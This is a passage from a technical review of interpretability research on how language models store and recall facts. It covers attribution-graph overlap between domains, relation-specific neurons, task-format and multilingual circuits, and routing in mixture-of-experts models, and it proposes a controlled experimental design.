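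Features also affect the output indirectly, through other features. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, add up all the routes:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $A$ is the table of direct contributions, $A^2$ covers routes with one node in between, $A^3$ covers routes with two, and so on. A feature's influence is its total effect on the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

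Pruning removes nodes and edges with little influence. The example in *circuit-tracer*, a free software library, keeps the nodes that account for 80 per cent of the influence and the edges that account for 95 per cent, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses the same thresholds. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so researchers group features with similar meanings and examine the connections between the groups.

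Because the method freezes attention, a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. This matters for factual recall, where attention heads extract the answer. Two domains could have different features in their graphs and still depend on the same heads.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers call "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both activate features for saying "Austin". The Dallas features also promote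 "Austin" more directly.

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the model represents content (the Texas features) separately from an operation (the "say a capital" features). They inhibited groups of features in the original model by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activity. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unaffected. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model produce words that were not capitals.

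Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". The same operation worked on some places that are not US states, though they had to inject those features more strongly. They suggest that such features fit the circuit less naturally, so the operation may be partly adapted to states. They present their examples as success cases and report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

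The prompt "The chemical symbol for gold is" should show the same division, between features for gold and features for giving a symbol. Neither kind is strictly a chemistry feature, since the gold features should be inactive on a prompt about iron, and the symbol features on a prompt about who discovered radium. A single index of sharing between chemistry and history mixes content features with operation features, which could easily be shared to different degrees.

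Content features also cross the boundaries between school subjects, so the graph for a geography question can contain history features. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares graphs before and after a factual edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. After the edit, some features for French history disappear, and some for Roman history, mythology and the Church appear.

### A direct test with three domains

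No published study appears to have compared attribution graphs for facts from chemistry, geography and history. The tools for such a study exist, and a proposed design follows.

1. Collect about 60 facts per domain that the model completes correctly. Match the prompts in length, word order and type of answer, and include several relations in each domain. A smaller set can hold the answer constant: "Polonium is named after the country of", "Warsaw is the capital of" and "The Solidarity movement began in" all lead to "Poland".
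2. Build one graph per prompt, always with the same transcoder and pruning thresholds. Identify each feature by its layer and number, wherever in the prompt it is active.
3. Keep the features that recur in at least half of a domain's graphs, and cut the three lists to equal length. A rule that a feature must appear in every graph would be too strict, because a feature present in 95 per cent of graphs has only about a 5 per cent chance of being in all 60.
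4. Calculate the Jaccard index for early, middle and late layers, both between random halves of one domain and between halves of different domains. Compare both with the chance overlap.
5. Separate the features on all three lists (the common set) from those on only one (the exclusive sets). Ablate each set in the original model, and test it on new prompts from every domain and on a task without recall, such as copying a name.

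Overlap alone cannot show whether domains rely on the same features, because a feature can appear in every graph and contribute little to any answer. If chemistry has its own features, ablating those found only in chemistry graphs should harm chemistry answers far more than history answers. If ablating the features common to all three domains harms recall in each of them but doesn't harm copying, then recall in all three depends on shared features.

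That ablation needs careful controls. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) ran swaps like the one from Texas to California in Gemma 2 2B, then repeated them with random features matched in number and layer. The random features almost never produced the new answer, but they suppressed the old one in 74 to 88 per cent of cases. In three of the four kinds of fact, they suppressed it more often than the features chosen for their meaning. These interventions were much stronger than an ordinary ablation, since they amplified some features twentyfold. Even so, the loss of "Au" after an intervention on chemistry features would mean little unless it were compared with the loss after the same intervention on an equal number of random features.

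Birardi and Paulo needed 14 to 24 minutes on a single graphics processor to build and analyse one graph, so 180 prompts would take only two to three days.

### Overlap between facts of one kind

Birardi and Paulo also provide the closest thing to a within-domain baseline, a comparison of the graphs for the Dallas and Oakland prompts in Gemma 2 2B. The two graphs shared 148 features, while 55 appeared only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland graph, a Jaccard index of 0.56. Their procedure gave 119 of the shared features the same label in both graphs, but it labeled another 15 "say Austin" in one and "say Sacramento" in the other. These 15 are probably features for naming state capitals in general, which the procedure labels by whatever answer the prompt requires. Researchers who compared labels instead of features would count them as different.

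The Dallas and Oakland graphs are unusually similar, at about the 93rd percentile of all pairs of states. The averages for the four kinds of fact are lower:

| Kind of fact | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.293 |
| Author of the book with a given character | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.184 |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.308 | 0.164 |
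| First name of a painting's artist | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.212 |

Birardi and Paulo describe these figures as overlap between different wordings of a prompt. But the figure for capitals comes from 1,225 pairs, exactly the number of ways to pair 50 cities, so the comparison seems to be between different entities.

In three of the four rows, overlap falls steadily from the early layers to the late ones. Early features often respond to particular words, and prompts built on one template share most of their words. Late features help produce the answer, which differs from prompt to prompt. A test on chemistry and history would probably find the same decline, whether or not the domains are separate. Birardi and Paulo found an index of 0.16 between two facts about company founders, so the same value between chemistry and history in the late layers would not by itself show that the domains are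 separate.

Each kind of fact here uses a single template and a single relation, so the averages probably overstate the overlap within a real domain. Two chemistry prompts, one about a symbol and one about a discoverer, should overlap less than two prompts built from the same template. Birardi and Paulo have released their graphs, so a first comparison across the four kinds would need no new experiments. However, relation, wording and type of answer would all vary along with the kind of fact.

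Some features respond mainly to one domain. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, compared the activity of Gemma features on a biology textbook with their activity on world history and geology textbooks. Many active features tracked punctuation, formatting or general phrasing. After filtering these out, the researchers had a set of biology features that tended to be active together in the same chapters. They selected these features for being distinctive, so the result cannot show how much biology shares with history. Their Jaccard index measures how often two features are active in the same sentence, not how much two domains overlap.

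### Features for operations and features for facts

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring sharing by comparing five tasks. It studies Gemma 2 2B with three types of autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features. Four of the tasks require the model to use information in the prompt: copying the word that followed an earlier sequence, giving the label that the prompt attached to certain words, completing rules about invented categories, and translating a word after some examples. Translation also draws on vocabulary the model has learned. The fifth task is plain recall, with prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of".

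For the first four tasks, the researchers kept features active at the last token in at least 90 per cent of the prompts. For city–country recall, they searched for features that, when copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, change "France" to "Japan" but do not change the city's language or continent.

| Features selected | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 5 | 4 |
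| Labelling | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| Invented rules | 78 | 22 | 20 |
| Translation | 27 | 14 | 16 |
| City–country recall | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |

Among the first four tasks, copying and labelling had the highest index, 0.40, in the TopK autoencoder. Four of the five copying features were also among the nine labelling features. In the ReLU autoencoder, no index exceeded 0.13. None of the features from these four tasks appeared in the city–country set in any of the three autoencoders.

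The selection rules probably explain much of the apparent clean separation between operations and facts in that last result. The ReLU city–country set holds about a fifth of the dictionary, so 78 random features would have about 15 in common with it, but the observed overlap is zero. The city–country search selects features whose activity differs between Paris and Tokyo, while the other rule selects features that are active on nearly every prompt. If a feature is equally active on two prompts, copying its activity from one to the other changes nothing and gives the search no basis for selecting it. Hoang and colleagues limit their claim to the selected sets rather than the whole dictionary.

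The Jaccard index is close to 0 when two sets differ greatly in size, even if one contains the other. If all 22 TopK features for invented rules had been among the 2,828 city–country features, the index would have been only 0.008, although containment would have been 1.

The ablations give firmer evidence for the operation features. Removing the nine TopK features for labelling cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine equally active random features cut it only to 93.6 per cent. In all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, removing the selected features hurt performance more than removing random ones. Each test used the task that the features came from, so the results do not show whether the same features also help the model recall facts, such as that Paris is in France.

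Hoang and colleagues then removed single features in many different contexts and found that the output rarely changed in a consistent direction. A feature shared by chemistry and history might therefore promote quite different words in each. Finding the same feature in two graphs is evidence that they share a component, but that component may not have the same function in both.

### Features for dates

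Govindan and colleagues looked for shared features in one type of recall, answering questions that depend on a year. They built transcoder graphs for such questions about sport, politics and culture between 2020 and 2024, and kept only the features active on the year itself. In Gemma 2 2B, 31 features appeared in every graph, all in layers 4 to 7. They respond to patterns such as years beginning with "20" and four-digit numbers used as years. For each year, about 40 features appeared in all of its graphs. Some year-specific features relate to events, including one for the coronavirus pandemic.

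Any feature present in every graph is also present in all the graphs for 2020, so the 40 features counted for a year may include the 31 found in every graph. If they do, two years have a Jaccard index of at least 31/49, or 0.63. If the 40 are in addition to the 31, the minimum is 31/111, or 0.28. Govindan and colleagues treat the groups as separate categories, which suggests the second reading, but their formulas support the first.

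The overlap between sport, politics and culture is less informative because some of it comes from identical prompt openings. If a prompt begins "In 2020", later words cannot affect the features active on the year, so these features are the same whether the question is about sport or politics. Only their influence on the answer can differ. A comparison of chemistry with history should leave out identical openings or report them separately.

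The common features matter for dated questions. Govindan and colleagues scored agreement with the expected answer from 0 to 1. Reversing the activity of the common features lowered the score for 2020 from 0.908 to 0.381, while reversing 31 random features lowered it to 0.736. Across the five years, reversing the common features lowered the score by 0.29 to 0.51 more than reversing random ones did. Scores on arithmetic and common-sense questions did not change in Gemma 2 2B or LLaMA 3.2 1B but changed considerably in Qwen3 4B. So in two of the three models, these features look like a small bottleneck for dated questions.

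The features for single years had a weaker effect. When the researchers amplified the features for 2020 fivefold on questions without a year, the score for the 2020 answers rose from 0.071 to 0.177. Stating the year in the question raised it to 0.351. They did not report whether removing the features for 2020 leaves answers about 2021 unchanged, which would show whether the model keeps the years separate. The common features respond to the form of a date, so the model could also use them to answer chemistry questions about the year of a discovery.

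### How the dictionary changes the result

Features depend on the autoencoder as well as the model, so changing the dictionary can change the overlap between domains even if the model stays the same. One reason is feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. Suppose chemistry and history have ten features each and share four of them. Together they have 16 different features, so the index is 4/16, or 0.25. A wider dictionary might split each of two shared features into a chemistry version and a history version, for instance replacing "discovery" with "discovery of an element" and "discovery of a continent". Each domain still has ten features, but they share only two, so the index falls to 2/18, or 0.11.

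*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a related problem from earlier research, in which a general feature, such as one for words that start with L, may stay inactive on "lion" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. In the same way, a feature for metals could be missing from the graph for gold even though the model treats gold as a metal. Repeating the analysis at several dictionary widths would help detect splitting, as would counting two features as shared when their directions are nearly the same.

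The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only those values. They matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted the pair as shared if both the reading and writing directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 30 per cent of features were shared between autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent between autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on the smaller Pythia-160M. Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a given run had no counterpart in any other run.

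Wider dictionaries had a smaller share of features in common, and longer training increased that share. ReLU autoencoders were more consistent than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller ReLU dictionaries had found more than 90 per cent of features in common. Many of the features without a counterpart still had a clear meaning, such as one for abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases.

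A chemistry circuit from one dictionary cannot be compared with a history circuit from another, because separately trained dictionaries can learn different features. If only 30 per cent of features have a counterpart, even two identical circuits of 100 features would have about 30 in common, an overlap index of 30/170, or 0.18. Using one dictionary for both domains avoids this problem, but the result still depends partly on chance, because another training run might have produced one general feature where this one produced two. A sound study would repeat the comparison with several independently trained dictionaries and report how much the index varies. The widely used Gemma Scope collection is unsuitable for this. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in it started from the same random seed.

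Measured overlap can also be too high if researchers read the circuits for two answers from the same attribution graph. A single graph usually covers several possible next tokens, all of which follow from the same prompt and the same active features. Suppose that 150 features are active and the 100 most influential are kept for each answer. The two sets must share at least 50 features, so the overlap index cannot be lower than 50/150, or 0.33, however differently the model arrives at the two answers. Circuits for "Au" and "1989" are comparable only if they come from separate prompts.

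## Whether knowledge divides by relation, wording or language instead

"The chemical symbol for gold is" and "The capital of France is" differ in domain, but they also differ in relation and in the form of the answer, which is a two-letter abbreviation for the first and a city name for the second. If a study finds separate circuits for these prompts, any of these differences could be the reason. People divide knowledge into school subjects for teaching, and a model that learns to predict text may group facts differently.

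### Adding up entity and relation

In the three-step account, heads extract the answer from the entity's position because the last position holds the matching relation. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that models do much of this selection by addition. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, on 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as the sport an athlete plays, the country a landmark is in and the main nutrient in a food. For each attention head, they calculated how much its output directly raises the score of each possible next token. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, they could also separate the contribution of the entity's tokens from that of the relation's tokens.

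One of their prompts is "The Colosseum is in the country of". Entity heads attend mainly to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. Relation heads attend mainly to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whichever landmark the prompt names. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP blocks at the last token raise the scores of countries in general. Here is the addition with invented numbers:

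| Contribution to the score | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither group of heads singles out Italy, but their sum does. The model's actual ranking reflects both groups, with Italy first, Albania second and Rome third.

Entity heads contribute facts about the subject even when the prompt calls for a different fact. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", an entity head still raises the score of "basketball". A circuit for a geography question about an athlete can therefore include a head that raises the scores of sports. Relation heads can also serve more than one domain. Head 31 in layer 13 is important for naming both sports and countries.

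On this account, "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is" should share the contributions from France but not the contributions from the relation, although both prompts are about geography. "The capital of France is" and "The chemical symbol for gold is" should differ in both. Some of the low overlap between domains would then occur because the entity and the relation change together.

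Chughtai and colleagues found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models. They did not measure how much each type contributes to recall, and they acknowledge that the boundaries between the types are somewhat arbitrary. A head counts as an entity head if the entity accounts for at least ten times as much of its effect on the answer as the relation does. Early results suggest that relation heads depend more on the entity in larger models, so the types may be less distinct in those models.

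*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* supports the idea that much of the information about the relation reaches the last position separately from the entity. The researchers trained probes to distinguish five relations, using five examples of each. Probes that read the output of individual attention heads just before the answer were right up to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65 per cent when the probes could use only what the heads had copied from the entity's last token.

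Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, take the separation further in a mathematical model. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store facts in the entities' vectors alone. Each entity's vector is roughly a sum of its answers, one for each relation:

$$x_s \approx \sum_r v_{r,\,g_r(s)}$$

Here $g_r(s)$ is the answer for entity $s$ under relation $r$, and $v$ is the vector for that answer under that relation. The MLP block only selects the term for the relation in the prompt. Small transformers trained on invented facts learned solutions of this kind. When the researchers froze the MLP block and gave the entities new vectors that encoded different facts, the block retrieved the new facts without further training.

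In such a model, ablating the neurons that select capitals would make every capital unavailable, even though those neurons store none of them. The damage would depend on the relation rather than the domain. Real models probably work less neatly, since early MLP blocks in GPT-2 supply much of the information about an entity. Ravfogel and colleagues also ran only preliminary experiments on pretrained language models.

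### Neurons for relations

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether neurons specialise by relation. They studied 12 relations, including a company's chief executive, a person's mother and a star's constellation, in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their average activity separated prompts about that relation from prompts about the others, and kept the top 3,000. They counted the outputs of all three weight matrices in each MLP block as neurons, which gives the smaller model 835,584 neurons instead of the usual 352,000.

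They then set these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 new facts per relation, none of which shared an entity with the prompts used to select the neurons. Accuracy on that relation fell clearly in most cases, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing just 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80 to 50 per cent. Knowledge of people's occupations was much harder to remove, and accuracy was still about 20 per cent after 50,000 neurons were zeroed. Because the test facts had new entities, the drop in accuracy can't come from neurons for particular people or stars.

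The sets still overlapped, even though this way of scoring neurons tends to reduce overlap. Two random sets of 3,000 neurons would share about 11. In the smaller model, the sets for a person's occupation and an athlete's position shared 297 (a Jaccard index of 0.05), and the sets for mother and father shared 2,053 (0.52). The same celebrities appear in many of the mother and father prompts, which probably explains part of that overlap.

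In both models, zeroing the constellation neurons also lowered accuracy on the continent where a landmark stands. One relation belongs to astronomy and the other to geography, but both concern where something is, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the neurons encode a general notion of location. In the larger model, many neurons were shared between relations about location, including the city of a company's headquarters, a landmark's country and a star's constellation. Labelling these relations business, geography and astronomy would make this look like sharing between three domains, though what the relations have in common is the kind of answer.

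Overlap between the neurons for two relations did not reliably predict whether zeroing one group would worsen answers about the other relation. The neurons for chief executives and for headquarters overlapped extensively, yet zeroing the chief executive neurons slightly improved answers about headquarters in both models. For some pairs, the effect differed between the models. Zeroing the neurons for a landmark's country improved answers about its continent in the smaller model but worsened them in the larger one. With 50 test facts per relation, one changed answer moves accuracy by two percentage points, so the smaller effects may be noise. The larger differences between the models suggest that which relations share neurons depends partly on the model.

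To find out why relations share neurons, Liu and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond to types of entity, such as companies, cities and landmarks. The neurons for the chief-executive relation overlapped with the company neurons, and the neurons for the headquarters relation overlapped with the city neurons. So two relations seem to share neurons when they start from the same type of entity or lead to the same type of answer. Most neurons, however, were in a relation's set or an entity type's set, but not both.

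This makes the term "chemistry neuron" ambiguous. Chemical elements rarely appear outside chemistry, so neurons that respond to elements would look like chemistry neurons in almost any test. They would partly separate chemistry from other domains, but the neurons used to name a discoverer could be different ones that are also used for history.

### The same fact in different formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model uses the same units for a given fact when it completes a sentence, answers an open question, chooses among options and judges whether a statement is true. The test covered five relations: a country's capital, a country's official language, a landmark's country, a company's headquarters and the instrument a musician plays.

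They first followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B. If the model had one store for each fact, once it could retrieve a fact in one format, it should soon have been able to retrieve it in any other format it had learned to handle. It failed to do so in 47.9 per cent of 1,031 testable cases. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3 per cent.

These failures are only partial evidence of separate storage, because a model can pick Paris out of four options by ruling out the others without being able to produce the name unaided. The results fit this explanation. Facts that appeared first in multiple-choice or true-or-false questions became available on time in the other formats (excluding true-or-false) in 3 to 42 per cent of cases. The range was 40 to 90 per cent for facts that appeared first in formats where the model has to produce the answer.

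The second experiment looked inside four finished models, OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion. For each fact in each format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a set of on–off switches for all the attention heads and neurons. The training rewarded sets that satisfied four conditions:

- Zeroing the selected units makes the model lose the fact in the target format.
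- Copying their activations into a prompt with the entity's name blanked out restores the answer.
- Neither intervention affects the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format.
- The set is as small as possible.

The experiments also replaced simple completion with questions that combine two facts, because these models were trained to respond to instructions. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, zeroing a fact's units lowered accuracy in the target format by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the target format, fell by at most 8 per cent. Copying the units' activations into the blanked prompt recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the accuracy lost to the blanking. The other models and relations gave similar results, although in the 27-billion-parameter model accuracy in some formats fell by as little as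 10 per cent.

The researchers trained the switches on five wordings of each prompt and tested them on two others. The units are therefore not specific to one wording, and task format appears to matter more than small changes of phrasing. The formats also differ in how well they separate, measured on a score where 0 means that a fact's units can be removed without side effects. Formats that require the model to produce an answer averaged 0.11, while true-or-false questions scored 0.25 and questions that ask for the wrong option scored 0.24. The average for these two and ordinary multiple choice was 0.21, which implies about 0.14 for ordinary multiple choice if all three count equally.

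The search looks for selective sets, so finding them does not show that a model naturally keeps one copy of each fact per format. Many sets of units in a model may support the same answer, and Elhelo and colleagues did not count them. A similar search that rewarded damage to chemistry and penalised damage to history might also find a selective set, even if the two domains shared most of their units. The result does show that a fact can become unavailable in one format but not in another. An ablation that leaves history intact in sentence completions might harm it in true-or-false questions, so a damage matrix should test every domain in more than one format.

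The separation was weaker when a model reasoned step by step before answering. On landmarks and their countries in Gemma 2 9B, zeroing a fact's units for the format being tested lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered directly, but by 12 to 30 per cent when it reasoned first. Zeroing the units for whichever other format did the most harm lowered accuracy by at most 8 per cent for direct answers, but by 11 to 31 per cent for answers with reasoning. Reasoning seems to let the model reach the fact through units it would otherwise use in other formats.

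### Circuits that differ only on paper

The circuit found can depend on the inputs used to find it, even when relation, wording and format stay the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied only how common the tokens were. The models had to copy from a random sequence, producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The tokens came from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they found three circuits in each of five Pythia models, 75 in all. Like Yao and colleagues, they searched by cutting connections between components one by one.

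The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. By the usual standard, this would mean that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. But repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits, and connections found in only one band generally helped in the others too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between differing circuits and shared function phantom specialization.

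The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, to check that their tests could detect real specialisation. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to give a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests correctly found differences in both the circuits and their function. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave the same result as the copying task.

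Domains probably differ in how common their words are, since "ytterbium" and "molybdenum" are rarer than "France" and "Germany". A chemistry circuit could therefore differ from a geography circuit because its words are rarer, as with the copying circuits. But copying requires no stored facts, and the study compared connections between whole components, so it leaves open whether rare and common entities use different neurons or features. At the component level, researchers could compare the chemistry and geography circuits by running each domain's prompts with only the other domain's circuit intact, as Rai and colleagues did with versions of one task.

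### One fact in several languages

Armstrong and colleagues found neurons that matter for Chinese or Spanish but hardly affect English, which could suggest that a model stores a separate set of facts for each language. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap* (2026), reached a different conclusion for facts. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. In English, the model went from Faris to the United States and answered "Washington", but in Italian it went from Faris to Canada and answered "Toronto".

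The researchers used attribution patching to find the neurons and attention heads behind each answer. Across 100 questions, the circuits for different languages shared a large group of neurons. One of these, in layer 24, responds to mentions of Washington in several languages and promotes the city's name in both English and Chinese. The two versions of the Faris question also used the same head, but it attended to information about America in English and about Canada in Italian. When the researchers amplified the America neurons tenfold and reversed the Canada neurons on the Italian prompt, the model answered "Washington".

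Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it in some languages. The correct English answer is better evidence that the model has the knowledge than the intervention is, because strongly amplifying neurons for America could produce "Washington" even if the model did not associate Faris with the United States in any language. However, the model answered only 23 per cent of the English questions correctly across the whole test, so for most questions there is no sign of knowledge that it fails to retrieve in other languages.

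They also retrained only the 40 heads that mattered most, using 2,000 Japanese examples. Accuracy rose from 10.0 to 20.3 per cent in Japanese, and from 15.3 to 18.6 per cent on average over eight languages. The gains in languages other than Japanese fit the idea that facts are shared across languages. But retraining 100 heads from the bottom of the ranking produced about two-thirds of the average gain, raising accuracy to 17.6 per cent. The choice of heads therefore seems to matter less than the paper's explanation implies.

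Liu and colleagues provide independent support for sharing between languages. They found their relation neurons with English prompts, then switched them off and asked the same questions in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. For most relations, accuracy fell in nearly all the languages. The clearest exception was in the larger model, where switching off the neurons for a landmark's country eliminated correct answers in English but not in German. These results are compatible with the existence of the selective Chinese and Spanish neurons, which may matter only for putting an answer into words.

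### Prompts that change one property at a time

A set of matched prompts could distinguish between these explanations, which a comparison of gold with France cannot do. Each row below changes only one property, as far as possible, with the expected answer in brackets.

| Property that changes | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The chemical symbol for gold is (Au) | The chemical symbol for silver is (Ag) |
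| How common the entity is | The chemical symbol for gold is (Au) | The chemical symbol for ytterbium is (Yb) |
| Relation | The capital of Turkey is (Ankara) | The largest city in Turkey is (Istanbul) |
| Type of answer | The element polonium is named after (Poland) | The element curium is named after (Marie and Pierre Curie) |
| Domain | Radium was discovered by (Marie and Pierre Curie) | The tomb of Tutankhamun was discovered by (Howard Carter) |
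| Wording | The chemical symbol for gold is (Au) | The symbol that chemists use for gold is (Au) |
| Task format | The chemical symbol for gold is (Au) | True or false: the chemical symbol for gold is Au (True) |
| Language | The chemical symbol for gold is (Au) | Le symbole chimique de l'or est (Au) |

Some properties can't be varied alone. Changing the domain also changes the entity, so the overlap between radium and the tomb needs to be compared with the overlap between two elements, such as radium and hydrogen. Asking about a fact as a true-or-false question also changes the type of answer. Each row would need many facts, and the entities in the two groups would need to have similar frequency unless frequency is the property under test.

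The most useful comparison varies both domain and relation. Two groups of prompts are about chemical elements, one on who discovered them and the other on the year of discovery, and two more groups cover the same questions for archaeological finds. If the model organises these facts by domain, the two chemistry circuits should overlap more with each other than with the history circuits. If it organises them by relation, the two discoverer circuits should overlap more with each other than with the year circuits. Discoverers and years are also different types of answer, so separating relation from answer type requires pairs like the two about Turkey.

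Controls of this kind would probably remove much of the difference between domains that Vaddi and Vaddi found in neurons that predict errors, since each domain had its own task. The head that Yu and colleagues linked to geography may also serve the relation "capital of" rather than a domain. This would be the case if it has no effect on the model's answers about official languages or continents.

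In Han and colleagues' study, matching the templates would probably narrow the gap between physical and social reasoning, but grammar would more likely remain separate from the other tasks. Armstrong and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for all four academic domains, so format cannot explain why ablation did more damage within a domain than outside it. The kind of work the questions require might explain it, because many quantitative questions call for calculation and most humanities questions call for recall.

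Better controls could also make domains look more separate, by removing the overlap that multiple-choice letters create between school subjects. Asking only for the names of discoverers would still leave some overlap, since every answer would be a person's name. A study would need several types of answer, each present in every domain.

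## Whether mixture-of-experts models give domains their own experts

Researchers who look for modules in an ordinary MLP block have to draw the boundaries themselves, and the result depends on how they draw them. A mixture-of-experts model has boundaries before training begins. Each layer has several smaller MLP blocks, the experts, in place of one large block. A router, which is a small network inside the layer, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

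$$y = \sum_{j \in A} g_j u_j$$

where $A$ is the set of chosen experts, $u_j$ is the output of expert $j$ and $g_j$ is the weight the router gives it. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight of them for any one token. "Gold" and "France" could therefore pass through completely different experts in every layer, although they would still share the attention heads.

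If models tend to organise knowledge by domain, a router should learn to send chemistry to some experts and history to others. Load balancing, which rewards the router during training for spreading tokens evenly, can work against this. Developers usually add it because routers easily end up sending most tokens to a few experts. Applied strictly to a batch of chemistry text, it would discourage the router from sending all of the text to a few chemistry experts.

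### Early studies of routing by topic

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the report on a model with eight experts per layer, compared which experts received tokens from different kinds of documents. At every layer, the distribution was very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. It differed only for a set of mathematics problems, and only slightly.

*OLMoE* (2024), which describes an open model with 64 experts per layer, provides evidence to the contrary. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, count it among the studies in which experts prefer text from particular domains. *OLMoE* also showed that routing settles early. At 40 per cent of pretraining, up to about 80 per cent of the router's choices already matched those of the finished model, compared with 12.5 per cent for random routing.

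Later work has mostly moved away from the idea of one expert per domain. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeated the Mixtral test on a newer model and again found little difference between kinds of documents. It contrasts the idea that an expert covers one coherent domain with the idea that it covers a collection of narrow, unrelated topics. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) attributes routing to the geometry of the model's internal vectors, which need not follow domains. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that a single neuron inside an expert was often enough to detect a concept, whereas in ordinary models this usually took several.

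Counting which tokens go to each expert is an imprecise test of whether domains have their own experts, because most words in a chemistry article are not about chemistry. An expert may also receive a token but contribute little to the output, and two domains can use the same expert but different neurons within it.

### Neurons inside the experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, compared neurons in six models with 60 to 256 experts per layer. They used nine groups of 128 documents. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of free-form text and one of multiple-choice questions, while code had only free-form text. They scored neuron $i$ of expert $e$ on a group of documents as

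$$I_i^e = \sqrt{\sum_t \left[p^e(t)\, a_i^e(t)\right]^2} \; \lVert w_i^e \rVert$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $p$ is the router's weight for the expert (zero if the router did not choose it) and $w$ is the vector the neuron adds to the output. A neuron can therefore rank highly for medicine because it responds strongly to medical text or because its expert receives many medical tokens.

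Zhou and colleagues kept the top 1, 3.125, 6.25 or 12.5 per cent of neurons in each layer, then compared the neurons kept for two halves of the same group of documents and for different groups. They measured containment, the share of one set's neurons that also appear in the other, which by chance would equal the percentage kept. At 6.25 per cent, two halves of one group shared 58 to 74 per cent of their neurons, depending on the model, while different groups shared 15 to 24 per cent. These correspond to Jaccard indices of roughly 0.41 to 0.59 and 0.08 to 0.13, with 0.03 expected by chance.

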